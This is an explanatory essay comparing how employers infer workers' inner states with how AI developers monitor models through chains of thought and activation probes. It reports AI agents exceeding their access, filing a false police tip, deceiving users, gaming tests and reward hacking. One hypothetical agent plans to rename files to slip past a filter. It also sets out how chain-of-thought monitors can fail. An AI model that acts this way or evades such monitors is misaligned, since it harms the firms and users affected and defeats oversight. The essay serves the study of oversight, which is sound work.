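# When it is legitimate to monitor the inner states of human workers and AI systems

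## What counts as monitoring an inner state

An inner state is a belief, feeling, intention or step of reasoning that an agent's conduct does not show directly. Monitoring it means inferring it from signs other than the agent's finished conduct. Employers monitor the inner states of their staff using messages, faces, voices, heart rates and occasionally brain activity. AI developers monitor those of their models using the text a model writes while it works on a problem and the numbers its network computes along the way. Research on electronic monitoring at work goes back to the 1980s, while the monitoring of AI reasoning is only a few years old. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, though they deal with similar cases.

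An engineer at a manufacturing firm is authorized to access a folder of designs for an unreleased product. She copies the folder, compresses it and attaches it to a draft email addressed to someone outside the company. The same week, an AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks on its own using the firm's files and email, copies and compresses the same folder and drafts a message to the same address. The security staff suspect a leak in both cases. The address may belong to a competitor, or to the firm's new patent lawyer, who is not yet in the directory.

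The AI half of the example is now realistic. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

### Conduct and intention

The security staff can wait to see whether the designs turn up outside the firm, which would settle what happened but too late to prevent it. They can look at actions, which here are the copying, the compressing and the address on the draft. Or they can try to establish what the engineer or the agent means to do with the files. This is intention inference, which means concluding from indirect signs what an agent means to do, before or apart from its doing it. While the message is still unsent, only intention inference would distinguish a leak from sending the files to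 the lawyer, unless somebody finds out whose address it is.

Whether someone is monitoring conduct or inferring intention depends on the conclusion they draw, whatever data they use. A security officer who concludes from a file log that an engineer copied a folder of designs at 21:40 has monitored conduct, while a colleague who concludes from the same log that she is about to sell the designs has inferred an intention. Reading an employee's email is intrusive, but if the email passes a price list to a rival, the reader can identify the breach without inferring anything about anyone's mind.

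The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. An explanatory passage, *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as the face or voice. The definition excludes software that only detects a readily apparent expression or gesture, unless it is used to infer an emotion. It also excludes pain and fatigue, which the recital counts as physical states, so a system that detects a tired pilot is not an emotion recognition system. Oddly, none of the recital's examples, which include happiness, anger, contempt and amusement, is what people would ordinarily call an intention.

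Definitions of AI monitoring differ in whether they refer to a system's conduct or its intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains the central term, monitorability, in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. This definition concerns the system's conduct, and the intentions it mentions are the developers'. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, instead recommends monitoring models for "the intent to misbehave". In practice, developers usually look for signs of intent because these may warn them of misbehaviour.

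### The ladder for people

*EPM 20/20* (Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues, 2020) defines electronic performance monitoring as the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information that bears directly or indirectly on job performance. The word "indirectly" makes this definition broad. Ball's review of 398 articles for the European Commission's research service, *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2021), found that employers now monitor four things: task performance; location and movement; relationships and reputation; and thoughts, feelings and physiology. She ranks the first as the least intrusive to monitor and the last as the most.

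The ranking can be divided into six levels by the signal the employer collects. The lowest is output, the work a person delivers. The second is activity logs, such as records of keystrokes, file copies and websites visited. The third is the content of messages, and it is the first level at which monitoring reaches inner states, since, as Ravid and colleagues observe, people express thoughts and attitudes in email that they do not show outwardly. The fourth is face and voice, which software can label as angry or anxious. The fifth is bodily signals such as heart rate, which a wristband can record. The highest is brain signals, which an employer can collect with electrodes in a headset.

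In the engineer's case, the third rung might yield a note to a friend about a new job that starts in June. The fifth might show that her pulse rose when she opened the folder, which could be due to guilt, a deadline, strong coffee or the knowledge that security staff are watching. A lower rung can therefore be more informative than a higher one, because people can state their purpose in a message, while a pulse has no content until somebody interprets it.

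The ladder also leaves out some of what makes monitoring intrusive. In *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, Kalischko and Riedl (2021) use the example of a call centre, where the number and length of an employee's calls are performance data, her conversations with colleagues are work behaviour, and her visits to the bathroom are a private matter. Recording the bathroom visits is the most invasive of the three, yet it involves no inner state. Kalischko and Riedl also find that monitoring invades privacy more as it narrows from the whole organisation to the department, the team and finally the individual. A fingerprint reader at the door takes data from the body, but only to establish who someone is.

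### How a language model works, and where a monitor fits

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train a neural network, which is in essence a very large set of adjustable numbers, on an enormous quantity of writing until it predicts well which token comes next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer the program then repeats one step. It turns every token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer recomputes the lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. From the final list the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Written out, for a text of tokens x₁ to xₜ the network computes

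p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

the probability of each possible next token given all those before it.

A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes between its first and last layers. They hold whatever the network has computed about the text at that point, such as that "folder" refers to the design files or that the person giving instructions is an engineer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information but, as raw numbers, opaque to a human reader.

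Developers train many current models to write at length before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, likens it to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself. While the network computes a single token, information can move only upwards through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow therefore has to go through the written text, which the network reads back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats the chain of thought as a kind of working memory. Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, calls it a stroke of luck that models reason in readable text, because ten years ago researchers expected agents to reason entirely in numbers, so that supervisors could watch their behaviour but gain no insight into their goals, beliefs and plans. However,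 a model can also do some of its reasoning in the activations without writing it down.

A model that only produces text can still act, because the software around it treats certain pieces of text, called tool calls, as commands. To send the designs, the agent writes a line naming the mail program, the recipient and the attachment, and the software carries it out. A monitor can act in the short interval before the software sends the email.

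A monitor is a person, an ordinary program or another AI model that reads the signals and raises a warning. Older security tools remain in use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly add a language model as the monitor. This model reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Typically, it receives a record of the agent's work and a description of what to look for, then returns a score. If the score passes the developer's threshold, the software holds the tool call or alerts a person. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, March 2025) describes a monitor of this kind that read models' chains of thought and caught them subverting the tests in coding tasks and deceiving users.

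One tool for monitoring a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as deception, from the activations alone. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by cheating instead of doing the work its developers wanted. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, calls reading outputs and written reasoning "black-box" monitoring and inspecting activations directly "white-box" monitoring.

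The ladder for models therefore has four rungs: output, tool calls, chain of thought and activations. The table shows it next to the human ladder, with evidence that might be found at each rung in the case of the confidential files.

| Kind of signal | The engineer | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Output: the designs appear outside the firm | Output: the designs appear outside the firm |
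| Action | Activity logs: she copied and compressed the folder | Tool calls: it copied the folder and addressed a message |
| Language | Messages: she tells a friend about a new job | Chain of thought: it notes that a filter blocks such files and plans to rename them |
| Outward expression | Face and voice: she sounds tense on a call | None |
| Internal process | Bodily and brain signals: her pulse rises | Activations: a probe for deception gives a high score |

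The rows match only roughly. An engineer addresses a message to another person, who might repeat it, whereas a chain of thought has no addressee. Its nearest human equivalent would be a private notebook that the employer had supplied and could open at any time. The difference is bigger in the bottom row. Scalp electrodes pick up a faint, blurred sample of brain activity, while a developer who runs a model can record every activation exactly but lacks an interpretation of the recordings. For the model, "intrusion" means, for now, only how far monitoring reaches beyond conduct into the process that produces it, whether or not that wrongs anyone.

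### What "intention" means when the agent is a model

We can say that a model intends something without assuming that it has a mind, because "intention" can name a functional state, one that we identify by what it does. In this sense, an agent intends to send the files if it is in a state that makes sending them more likely and that organises its other steps towards that end. Suppose the mail system rejects the attachment. An agent that made the tool call by accident will probably report an error, while one with the intention will tend to look for another route, such as a smaller archive or a file-sharing site. The state predicts what the agent will do across circumstances, which is what a monitor needs to know. It does not tell us whether the agent has experiences. We can also describe the engineer's intention functionally, though few people doubt that she has experiences as well.

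The functional reading makes much of the technical literature less startling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which the model Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested. On this reading, Claude's activations carried the information that the situation was a test, and its text did not mention it. In the title of Goodfire's work, models "know" they are cheating; the underlying finding is that an internal signal accompanies cheating. A signal may accompany an act without producing it, as a raised pulse does, and then it is useful evidence of an intention but not the intention itself.

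### Accuracy and permission

An inference about someone's inner state may be inaccurate, and making it may be wrong even if it is accurate. *Recital 44* of the EU's AI Act, which explains the ban on emotion detection in workplaces and education, raises both concerns without separating them. It first objects that these systems are unreliable, lack specificity and generalise poorly, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It then objects that the systems are intrusive and that employers hold more power than the people they would be monitoring.

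Better technology would answer the objection that monitoring is unreliable, but not the objection that it is intrusive. A headset that never erred would show that the engineer means to leak the designs, but also that the man at the next desk is grieving and that a third colleague has begun to think about organising a union. It would be more intrusive than an inaccurate headset because it would disclose more. Nor would consent make a worthless device informative, even if the whole staff gave it willingly. The two objections are connected when an employer defends an intrusion by the good it does, because the inference must be accurate enough to do that good.

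Nearly all the published work on monitoring AI systems addresses accuracy. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), for instance, treats monitorability as a pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments a developer uses to justify confidence in a system, and names actions, activations and chains of thought as places to look. Whether the developer may look is not an issue in that paper, but it would become one if a model were a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake.

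### Who watches, who is watched and who benefits

Employers monitor workers through managers and, increasingly, through software, and those workers depend on them for a living. Ball argues that surveillance always involves an exercise of power, because it gathers data about people in order to influence them. She also accepts that employers have legitimate reasons for it: to use resources efficiently, protect commercial confidentiality, comply with the law and prevent crime. The engineer's employer could cite the last three. The firm gets most of the benefit, but workers also gain from some monitoring, for example when it keeps them safe in hazardous settings. A worker may support the monitoring that helps them and oppose the rest.

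A wider range of organisations monitors AI systems. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments all use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Monitoring inside the companies is more closed. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of the agents it runs internally, and proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company to check the monitors. Monitoring benefits the developer, which can use an agent it would otherwise have to hold back. It also benefits users and outsiders such as Hugging Face, who bear the damage when an agent goes wrong. The agent itself does not obviously benefit.

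Monitoring an AI system can also mean monitoring people. If an agent handles a firm's mail, its chain of thought may repeat what employees have written. Its activations can reveal more. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated a model's activations into text, the text included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. A firm that monitors its agent's activations may therefore learn things about employees that they never told it.

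## How employers infer what workers think and feel

Employers have five main methods for inferring inner states: the polygraph, written integrity tests, software that labels emotions in faces and voices, insider-threat scoring, and sensors for fatigue or brain activity. In each, someone records a sign, attributes it to a mental state, and uses the result to decide whom to hire, whom to trust with secrets, or whom to send home to rest. The sign nearly always has other possible causes, so a method is reliable only to the extent that it can rule them out.

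### The polygraph

US federal agencies have used polygraphs since 1951. *DCSA polygraph, a step closer to a more trusted workforce* (Bassett, 2025) reports that there are 30 federal polygraph programmes, whose examiners all train at one government centre in South Carolina. Some agencies test job applicants. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) found that three parts of the Department of Homeland Security tested applicants for law-enforcement posts, and that the border agency conducted 78% of these tests in fiscal year 2016. Agencies also use polygraphs to investigate suspected offences. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that in August 2026 investigators asked about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff whether they had given unauthorized information to journalists. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over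 leaks of sensitive information* reports that some of the highest-ranking officials in the US military had to take part.

A polygraph records bodily changes such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. None of these changes is unique to lying, and some people react more strongly than others, so an examiner can learn little from a racing heart on one question. Examiners therefore compare one person's reactions to different questions, often using the comparison-question test. The National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the US government, describes the procedure in its review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

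Suppose the security staff test the engineer who copied the designs. The examiner first interviews her for anywhere from half an hour to two hours or more about the test, her medical history and the suspected leak. Relevant questions are about the leak itself, such as "Did you send those files to anyone outside the company?" Comparison questions are about vaguer misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" Most people have, at least as children, but the examiner words the instructions to make her feel she should say no. In the directed-lie version of the test, the examiner tells her to lie by answering no. The examiner then attaches the sensors and goes through the questions several times, mixed with neutral ones such as "Is today Friday?"

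The theory is that an innocent engineer will react more to the comparison question, because she is lying in her answer and feels uneasy about it, while a guilty one will react more to the relevant question, because she has more to lose. In a common scoring system, the examiner rates the difference between the two reactions on a seven-point scale for each bodily measure and adds up the ratings. A total beyond a preset threshold counts as a "significant response".

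The National Research Council lists the steps needed to conclude from that total that she lied. Lying about the relevant question must produce a mental state that the comparison question does not. That state must cause particular bodily changes, the instrument must detect them, the scoring must capture the part of them caused by deception, and the examiner must interpret the score correctly. The first step seems the weakest, because an honest engineer who realises that her job depends on one question may well fear that question more than any other. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may show the reactions examiners expect of liars if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

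To measure accuracy, the review used an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. One can read it as the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more deceptive-looking score than a randomly chosen truthful person:

A = P(score of a liar > score of a truthful person).

The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations. The median was 0.85 for the comparison-question tests among them, and seven sets of data from real investigations gave 0.89. The share of correct verdicts can differ from 86%, because it also depends on the threshold and on how many of the people tested are lying. At thresholds that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the test caught from 43% to 100% of the liars, depending on the study. The review concluded that tests about specific incidents distinguish lies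 from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection".

Even these figures are probably too high. The laboratory subjects were mostly students, military trainees and other volunteers, typically lying about a mock crime, with little to lose if they failed. In field studies, it is hard to establish who lied. Researchers often rely on confessions, but suspects tend to confess after failing a test. A liar who passes may never be questioned again, in which case the data omit the test's error. Field examiners also tend to know some of the evidence beforehand, and their expectations can influence how they conduct the test.

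Screening a workforce is harder than investigating an incident. When the employer suspects no particular leak, the examiner has to ask something like "Have you ever revealed classified information?" An honest person may be unsure of the answer if, to use the National Research Council's example, they once went to the bathroom and left a classified computer without its secure screen saver. Such broad questions also resemble the comparison questions, which blurs the contrast the test depends on. With job applicants, the examiner must also predict future conduct, such as spying, from different past conduct, such as drug use. The Council judged accuracy in screening "almost certainly lower" than in investigations and too low for federal agencies to rely on. The Pentagon's question about journalists falls between screening and investigation, because the leaks were real but "unauthorized information"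 can cover a great deal.

Supporters of the comparison-question test put its accuracy at 90% or better and cite the 2003 review in support. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018), which surveys the research published since that review, rejects their reading of it. It finds that the quality of the studies had changed little and that the review's conclusions still stand, including that the test's error rate is unknown.

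The US Defense Department has defended the polygraph by pointing to what people admit during the test. ClearanceJobs (2012), a news site for people with security clearances, reported that more than 43,000 of the department's tests yielded 3,903 admissions of misconduct, about one for every eleven tests. According to a department study quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, most of this information, which ranged from minor security infractions to serious felonies, would otherwise have stayed hidden.

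Admissions can be valuable, but they are not evidence that the polygraph detected a lie, since people may confess only because they believe it will. Some examiners encourage this belief by having the examinee pick a playing card and then, while connected to the machine, deny picking each card in turn. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs probably help deter violations and elicit admissions, but attributed this to people's beliefs about the test, which are separate from its accuracy. It expected screening to catch only a small proportion of the serious offenders who admit nothing. Innocent people can also get into difficulty because they have nothing to admit. If an innocent person shows a significant response that she cannot explain, examiners may test her repeatedly, and the department may grant her only conditional access to secrets.

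### Written integrity tests

An integrity test is a questionnaire, usually for job applicants. Some versions have direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether the applicant has ever taken goods from an employer or how severely a firm should punish a cashier who steals. Others cover traits such as dependability without mentioning theft. The employer adds up the answers and uses the total to rank or reject applicants. Employers infer that people who excuse theft, or who describe themselves as careless and impulsive, are more likely to misbehave once hired.

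Researchers measure how well integrity tests work by their validity, the correlation between test scores and some measure of later behaviour. It is 0 if the scores predict nothing and 1 if they predict perfectly. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 of these correlations, covering 576,460 data points. It estimated a validity of .41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance and found substantial validities for theft, disciplinary problems and absenteeism. These results are strong by the standards of personnel selection.

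Critics pointed out that much of the evidence for integrity tests came from unpublished studies by the companies that sell them. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, therefore set stricter rules for including studies, which left 104 studies and 134 samples. Their results for misconduct at work depended heavily on how it was measured. The tests' validity was .42 when workers reported their own misconduct, .11 when other people reported it, and .15 when it was taken from employee records.

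The two teams then argued over which studies belonged in the analysis. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected that the newer analysis used only part of the available data, included scales that were not integrity tests, and had important flaws in its analysis. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that they had reviewed as many of the 1993 paper's studies as they could obtain, and that only about 30% met their criteria.

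The two papers' headline figures are not directly comparable, since the .41 concerns job performance and the lower figures concern misconduct. The gap within the later paper, between .42 for self-reports and .15 for employee records, is more informative and has at least two explanations. Candid people will admit both to bad attitudes on the test and to bad behaviour afterwards, which may inflate the self-report figure. Employee records lower the figure because they contain only the misconduct that somebody noticed and wrote down. The true figure may well lie between the two.

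If test scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve, an applicant in the worse half of scores on a test with a validity of .42 has about a 64% chance of also being in the worse half for misconduct. At a validity of .15, the chance is about 55%, compared with 50% for a random guess. A firm that hires thousands of people might still gain from using the weaker test, but it would learn very little about any one applicant.

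It is also unclear whether the tests measure integrity in particular. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report by Ones and colleagues, found that scores predict a broad range of disruptive behaviour better than they predict theft alone. This would fit if the questions measured general unreliability, of which dishonesty is only one form. A low score may then reflect a tendency to oversleep rather than to steal.

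### Emotion recognition from face and voice

Emotion-recognition software typically finds a face in a video and measures the position or movement of features such as the brows and the corners of the mouth. It passes the measurements to a classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples, which gives a score for each of a few emotions, such as anger or happiness. Software for voices does the same with pitch, loudness and pace. An employer might use the scores to coach call-centre staff, check on drivers or assess candidates in a video interview.

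The labels in the examples usually come from people who judged what emotion the pictures showed, or from actors who posed the emotion on request. The classifier therefore learns to reproduce observers' opinions. It can match those opinions almost every time and still be wrong about what the person in the picture felt.

Psychological evidence suggests that facial movements are an unreliable guide to emotion. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on the subject. They found that people scowl on average about 25% of the time when they are angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. At other times angry people may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp, and people also scowl when they are not angry. A later essay,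 republished by Pocket, gives a figure of about 35% for people in urban cultures. On either figure, software that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

A follow-up study, described in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, used machine learning to analyze photographs of professional actors portraying emotional scenes. The actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of facial movements, and similar movements did not reliably go with the same emotion. Acted emotion is not felt emotion, but actors are trained to make emotions easy to read, so if each emotion had a fixed facial expression, one would most expect to see it in their performances.

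Faces do carry some information about emotion. Barrett and colleagues accept that people make certain facial movements when angry or sad more often than chance would predict. A colleague who knows the engineer, and knows that she has just lost a week's work, can use her scowl to help judge how she feels. But a camera that records only the scowl cannot distinguish anger from concentration. A raised voice presumably presents the same difficulty, since it may come from anger, excitement or a bad telephone line.

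### Insider-threat scoring

An insider threat, in security jargon, is a person with authorized access who harms the organisation, on purpose or by accident. Many firms use software to find such people among their staff. It first learns a baseline for each employee from logs of file access, email and web use, and then measures how far each day departs from it. Suppose the engineer normally copies about 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and on one evening copies 120. Her departure from the baseline is

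z = (120 − 20) / 10 = 10,

or ten standard deviations, which is extreme. The software may add points for other signs, such as compressing the files or addressing them to an unfamiliar recipient. Above some total it alerts an analyst, who can look further into her activity, restrict her access or open an investigation.

So far the software has measured her conduct, and it is probably right that the evening was unusual for her. The next step is to infer her state of mind. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tools in use and lists "behavioral intent" among the things firms want from them. The signs it gives of people who do harm deliberately are disregard for policies, resentment towards the organisation, financial hardship and attempts to gain access beyond one's permissions, the only sign of the four that involves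 trying to reach the firm's data.

They also describe insiders who wait for an opportunity, and who supposedly have the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, along with high intelligence, a calm manner and strong technical skills. Together, the two profiles fit many workers, since one includes an engineer who is bitter about her pay and the other at least partly describes any engineer who is calm, clever and good with computers.

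Validating such a score would require showing that confirmed leakers had scored higher than comparable colleagues before anyone caught them. Malicious insiders are few, and firms discover only some of them. Investigators also look hardest at the people the software flags, so they find its successes more easily than its misses, much as in field studies of polygraphs. A list of traits drawn from past offenders cannot replace this evidence, because it does not show how many loyal employees have the same traits, and plenty are short of money or annoyed with their managers.

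Gelman and colleagues write that current practice produces too many alerts, which can hide the important signs, and they recommend tuning the tools to more relevant indicators. They also note that most insider threats are unintentional, and that human error accounts for about 80% of the harmful actions in the unintentional group. So even when an odd log entry does point to real damage, the most common explanation is a mistake.

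### Fatigue caps and brain sensors

Brain sensors for the workplace use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the averaged firing of huge numbers of neurons through the scalp. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, EEG can reveal overall states such as alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety. Consumer devices record EEG less well than laboratory equipment because their makers design them to look stylish or fit inside headphones. However, AI has made it easier to extract a usable signal from the noise.

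Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, describes the workplace versions in Duke Magazine's *The extent of employee surveillance is greater than you know*. SmartCap, an Australian company, makes a device that monitors workers' brain waves for signs of an oncoming microsleep, a lapse into sleep that can be fatal at the wheel of a truck. Emotiv sells earbuds that track employees' stress and attention, and has worked with the software company SAP on a system that gives workers and their managers feedback on mental load. Farahany writes that more than 5,000 companies have adopted SmartCap's technology and that Chinese state-run firms regularly monitor the brains of thousands of workers, but she gives no source for either number. Scientific American's article notes that reliable counts are scarce even for consumer headsets.

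Of all these uses, detecting fatigue is the most likely to work. The employer infers drowsiness directly from a pattern typical of a drowsy brain, and can check the inference against the driver's performance, since a drowsy driver soon reacts late or misses a signal. The consequence for the driver is also small, since it is only a break. If the firm keeps no record of who gets tired, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

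Attention is harder to interpret. A low score may mean that the engineer is bored, that an earbud has slipped or that she has stopped reading to think. A high score doesn't show what she is attending to, which may not be her work. A manager who treats the score as a measure of effort is adding that interpretation to the data.

No headset of this kind reads intentions, although researchers have decoded them under very different conditions. Scientific American's article describes Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash and had electrodes implanted in her brain as part of a clinical trial. The system trained on her brain signals while she imagined playing a keyboard, and could then detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried. The trial had a willing participant, sensors inside her brain and a small set of possible actions, none of which an employer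 has when trying to find out whether a worker intends to leak a file next week.

### Ruling out the other causes

How strongly a sign supports a conclusion depends on how much commoner it is when the conclusion is true than when it is false, that is, on the ratio

P(sign | state) / P(sign | no such state).

If the engineer scowls in 25% of her angry moments and 5% of her other moments, a scowl is five times as likely when she is angry, and is fair evidence of anger. If she also scowls 25% of the time when she is merely reading, the ratio is one, and a scowl doesn't help distinguish anger from reading. Research on scowling in anger measures only how often angry people scowl, and profiles of past leakers likewise describe only the leakers. Polygraph studies measure both guilty and innocent people. In the laboratory studies with a false positive rate of about 10%, guilty people were roughly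 4 to 10 times as likely to fail the test as innocent people. How far an employer should trust a warning also depends on the base rate, the share of the people tested who are guilty.

An employer can raise the ratio by arranging the test so that the innocent causes of a sign cancel out. Polygraph examiners have a procedure that does this, the concealed information test. Suppose the designs had turned up at a competitor, and only the investigators and the thief knew which file-sharing site the thief had used. The examiner names that site and four others, and asks the engineer about each. She will say no every time, whether she is guilty or innocent. If she is innocent she may be terrified, but she has no reason to be more terrified of one site than of another, and will react most strongly to the right one only by chance, one time in five. If the examiner has four such details to ask about,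 the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right answer every time is

(1/5)⁴ = 1/625.

The concealed information test looks for recognition, which has fewer innocent causes than fear, but its measured advantage over the comparison-question test is smaller than this would suggest. The National Research Council found median accuracy indexes of 0.88 and 0.85 respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

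The procedure also requires a known incident with some details that have not become public, so employers cannot use it for general screening. It would not help in the original case either, because the engineer's message is still a draft. Nothing has happened yet for her to recognise, and the security staff want to know what she will do.

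## How developers read a model's reasoning and activations

The firm's AI agent drafted the same message as the engineer, and the security staff also want to know what the agent will do. They can monitor it without cuffs or electrodes. The agent has written down some of its reasoning, which a monitor can read directly. Reading its activations is harder and requires either a probe or a tool that translates them into text.

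### From written reasoning to a warning

Suppose an employee has told the agent to get the design files ready for review. The agent writes some reasoning, makes a tool call, reads the result and writes more, while a second model scores the record for attempts to send confidential files outside the firm. If the score is too high, the software can block the message, replace it with a safer action or hold it for closer review. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists these three responses and notes that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful if a warning only makes the software ask the model to try again, since that takes little compute.

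Developers choose how much of the record the monitor receives. An action-only monitor receives the tool calls, their results and the final answer. A chain-of-thought-only monitor receives only the reasoning. A full-context monitor receives everything, and OpenAI uses one to monitor GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes a system whose first layer flags cases liberally and whose second layer is more selective. The system ranks the problems it finds by urgency and pages the security team for those in the highest rank.

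From the agent's actions alone, the security staff would learn only what they learn from the engineer's file log, which shows a copied folder and an unfamiliar address. The agent might mention in its reasoning that the address belongs to the new patent lawyer, or that a rival has asked for the designs. Models often write such things plainly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

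After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI itself judged that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use the incident to show what developers stand to lose if models' reasoning becomes less informative.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

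*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al.) gives two reasons to expect useful reasoning in a model's chain of thought. The model may tend to think out loud, writing down its plans even when it could manage without doing so. On hard tasks, it may also need to write out its reasoning to complete the task.

The argument for necessity rests on the fixed number of layers in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A network with L layers can perform at most L successive steps per token, so writing T tokens allows a chain of up to roughly

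L × T

steps. With 80 layers, a model that writes nothing can perform 80 steps in a row, while one that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 80,000. Any calculation that needs more than 80 successive steps must leave some intermediate result in the text.

The paper concludes that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. The architecture supports only the first claim. Because nothing in the network stops a model from giving words private meanings, the second relies on the observation that models trained on human writing tend to keep using words as people do.

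Monitoring a model's reasoning is also useful because developers mostly reward the final answer, not the reasoning. Training therefore puts less pressure on the reasoning to look harmless than on the answer. The reasoning can contain an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

The argument has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The argument shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part could still stay in the activations. It also protects only against harms that take a lot of reasoning. Planning a long campaign of sabotage probably requires that much, but attaching a folder to an email does not. In the case of the design files, the monitor would rely entirely on the agent's tendency to write down its plans, so innocent-looking reasoning would be only weak evidence that the agent was innocent.

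The number of steps a model can perform without writing also varies with its design. In a looped transformer, information passes through the same layers several times before the network produces a token, which has much the same effect as adding layers. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses this design, though Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Several of the safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

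### The five conditions

Davies and Bearman break the usefulness of chain-of-thought monitoring down into five conditions, and propose something to measure for each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists in text, and the model needs it for complex tasks | The model reasons in its activations instead | Whether outside testers can see the raw reasoning and check the architecture |
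| The text is readable | It drifts into a shorthand people cannot follow | Legibility, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The text is faithful | It does not match the computation behind the answer | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harm | It is too weak, or the text misleads it | Share of harmful actions it misses |
| The reasoning adds something to the actions | The monitor does as well without it | Difference in detection with and without the reasoning |

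Each condition depends on the ones above it, so a failure near the top of the table can worsen several measurements at once. Davies and Bearman do not claim the list is complete, but every failure they found in the literature violates at least one of the five conditions.

Readability is the easiest to check. Davies and Bearman propose having a language model rate how easily a person could follow the text, after calibrating its ratings against those of human readers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a similar rating and another for coverage, which is whether the text includes all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Poor readability is already a practical problem. In a report on a case of misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to the agents' own reasoning.

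Faithfulness is harder to test because it can fail in at least three ways. In one, a model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. To detect this, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the cue changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of that answer.

In other cases, a model needs the extra computation from writing more tokens, but the words do not reflect what it is computing. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering parts of the reasoning. If the model still reaches the right answer just as often, the content of the reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

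Finally, the choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. Researchers can test for this by rewording the text without changing its meaning and checking whether the model's performance drops. None of the three tests covers all the failures, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer had reported a full set by October 2026.

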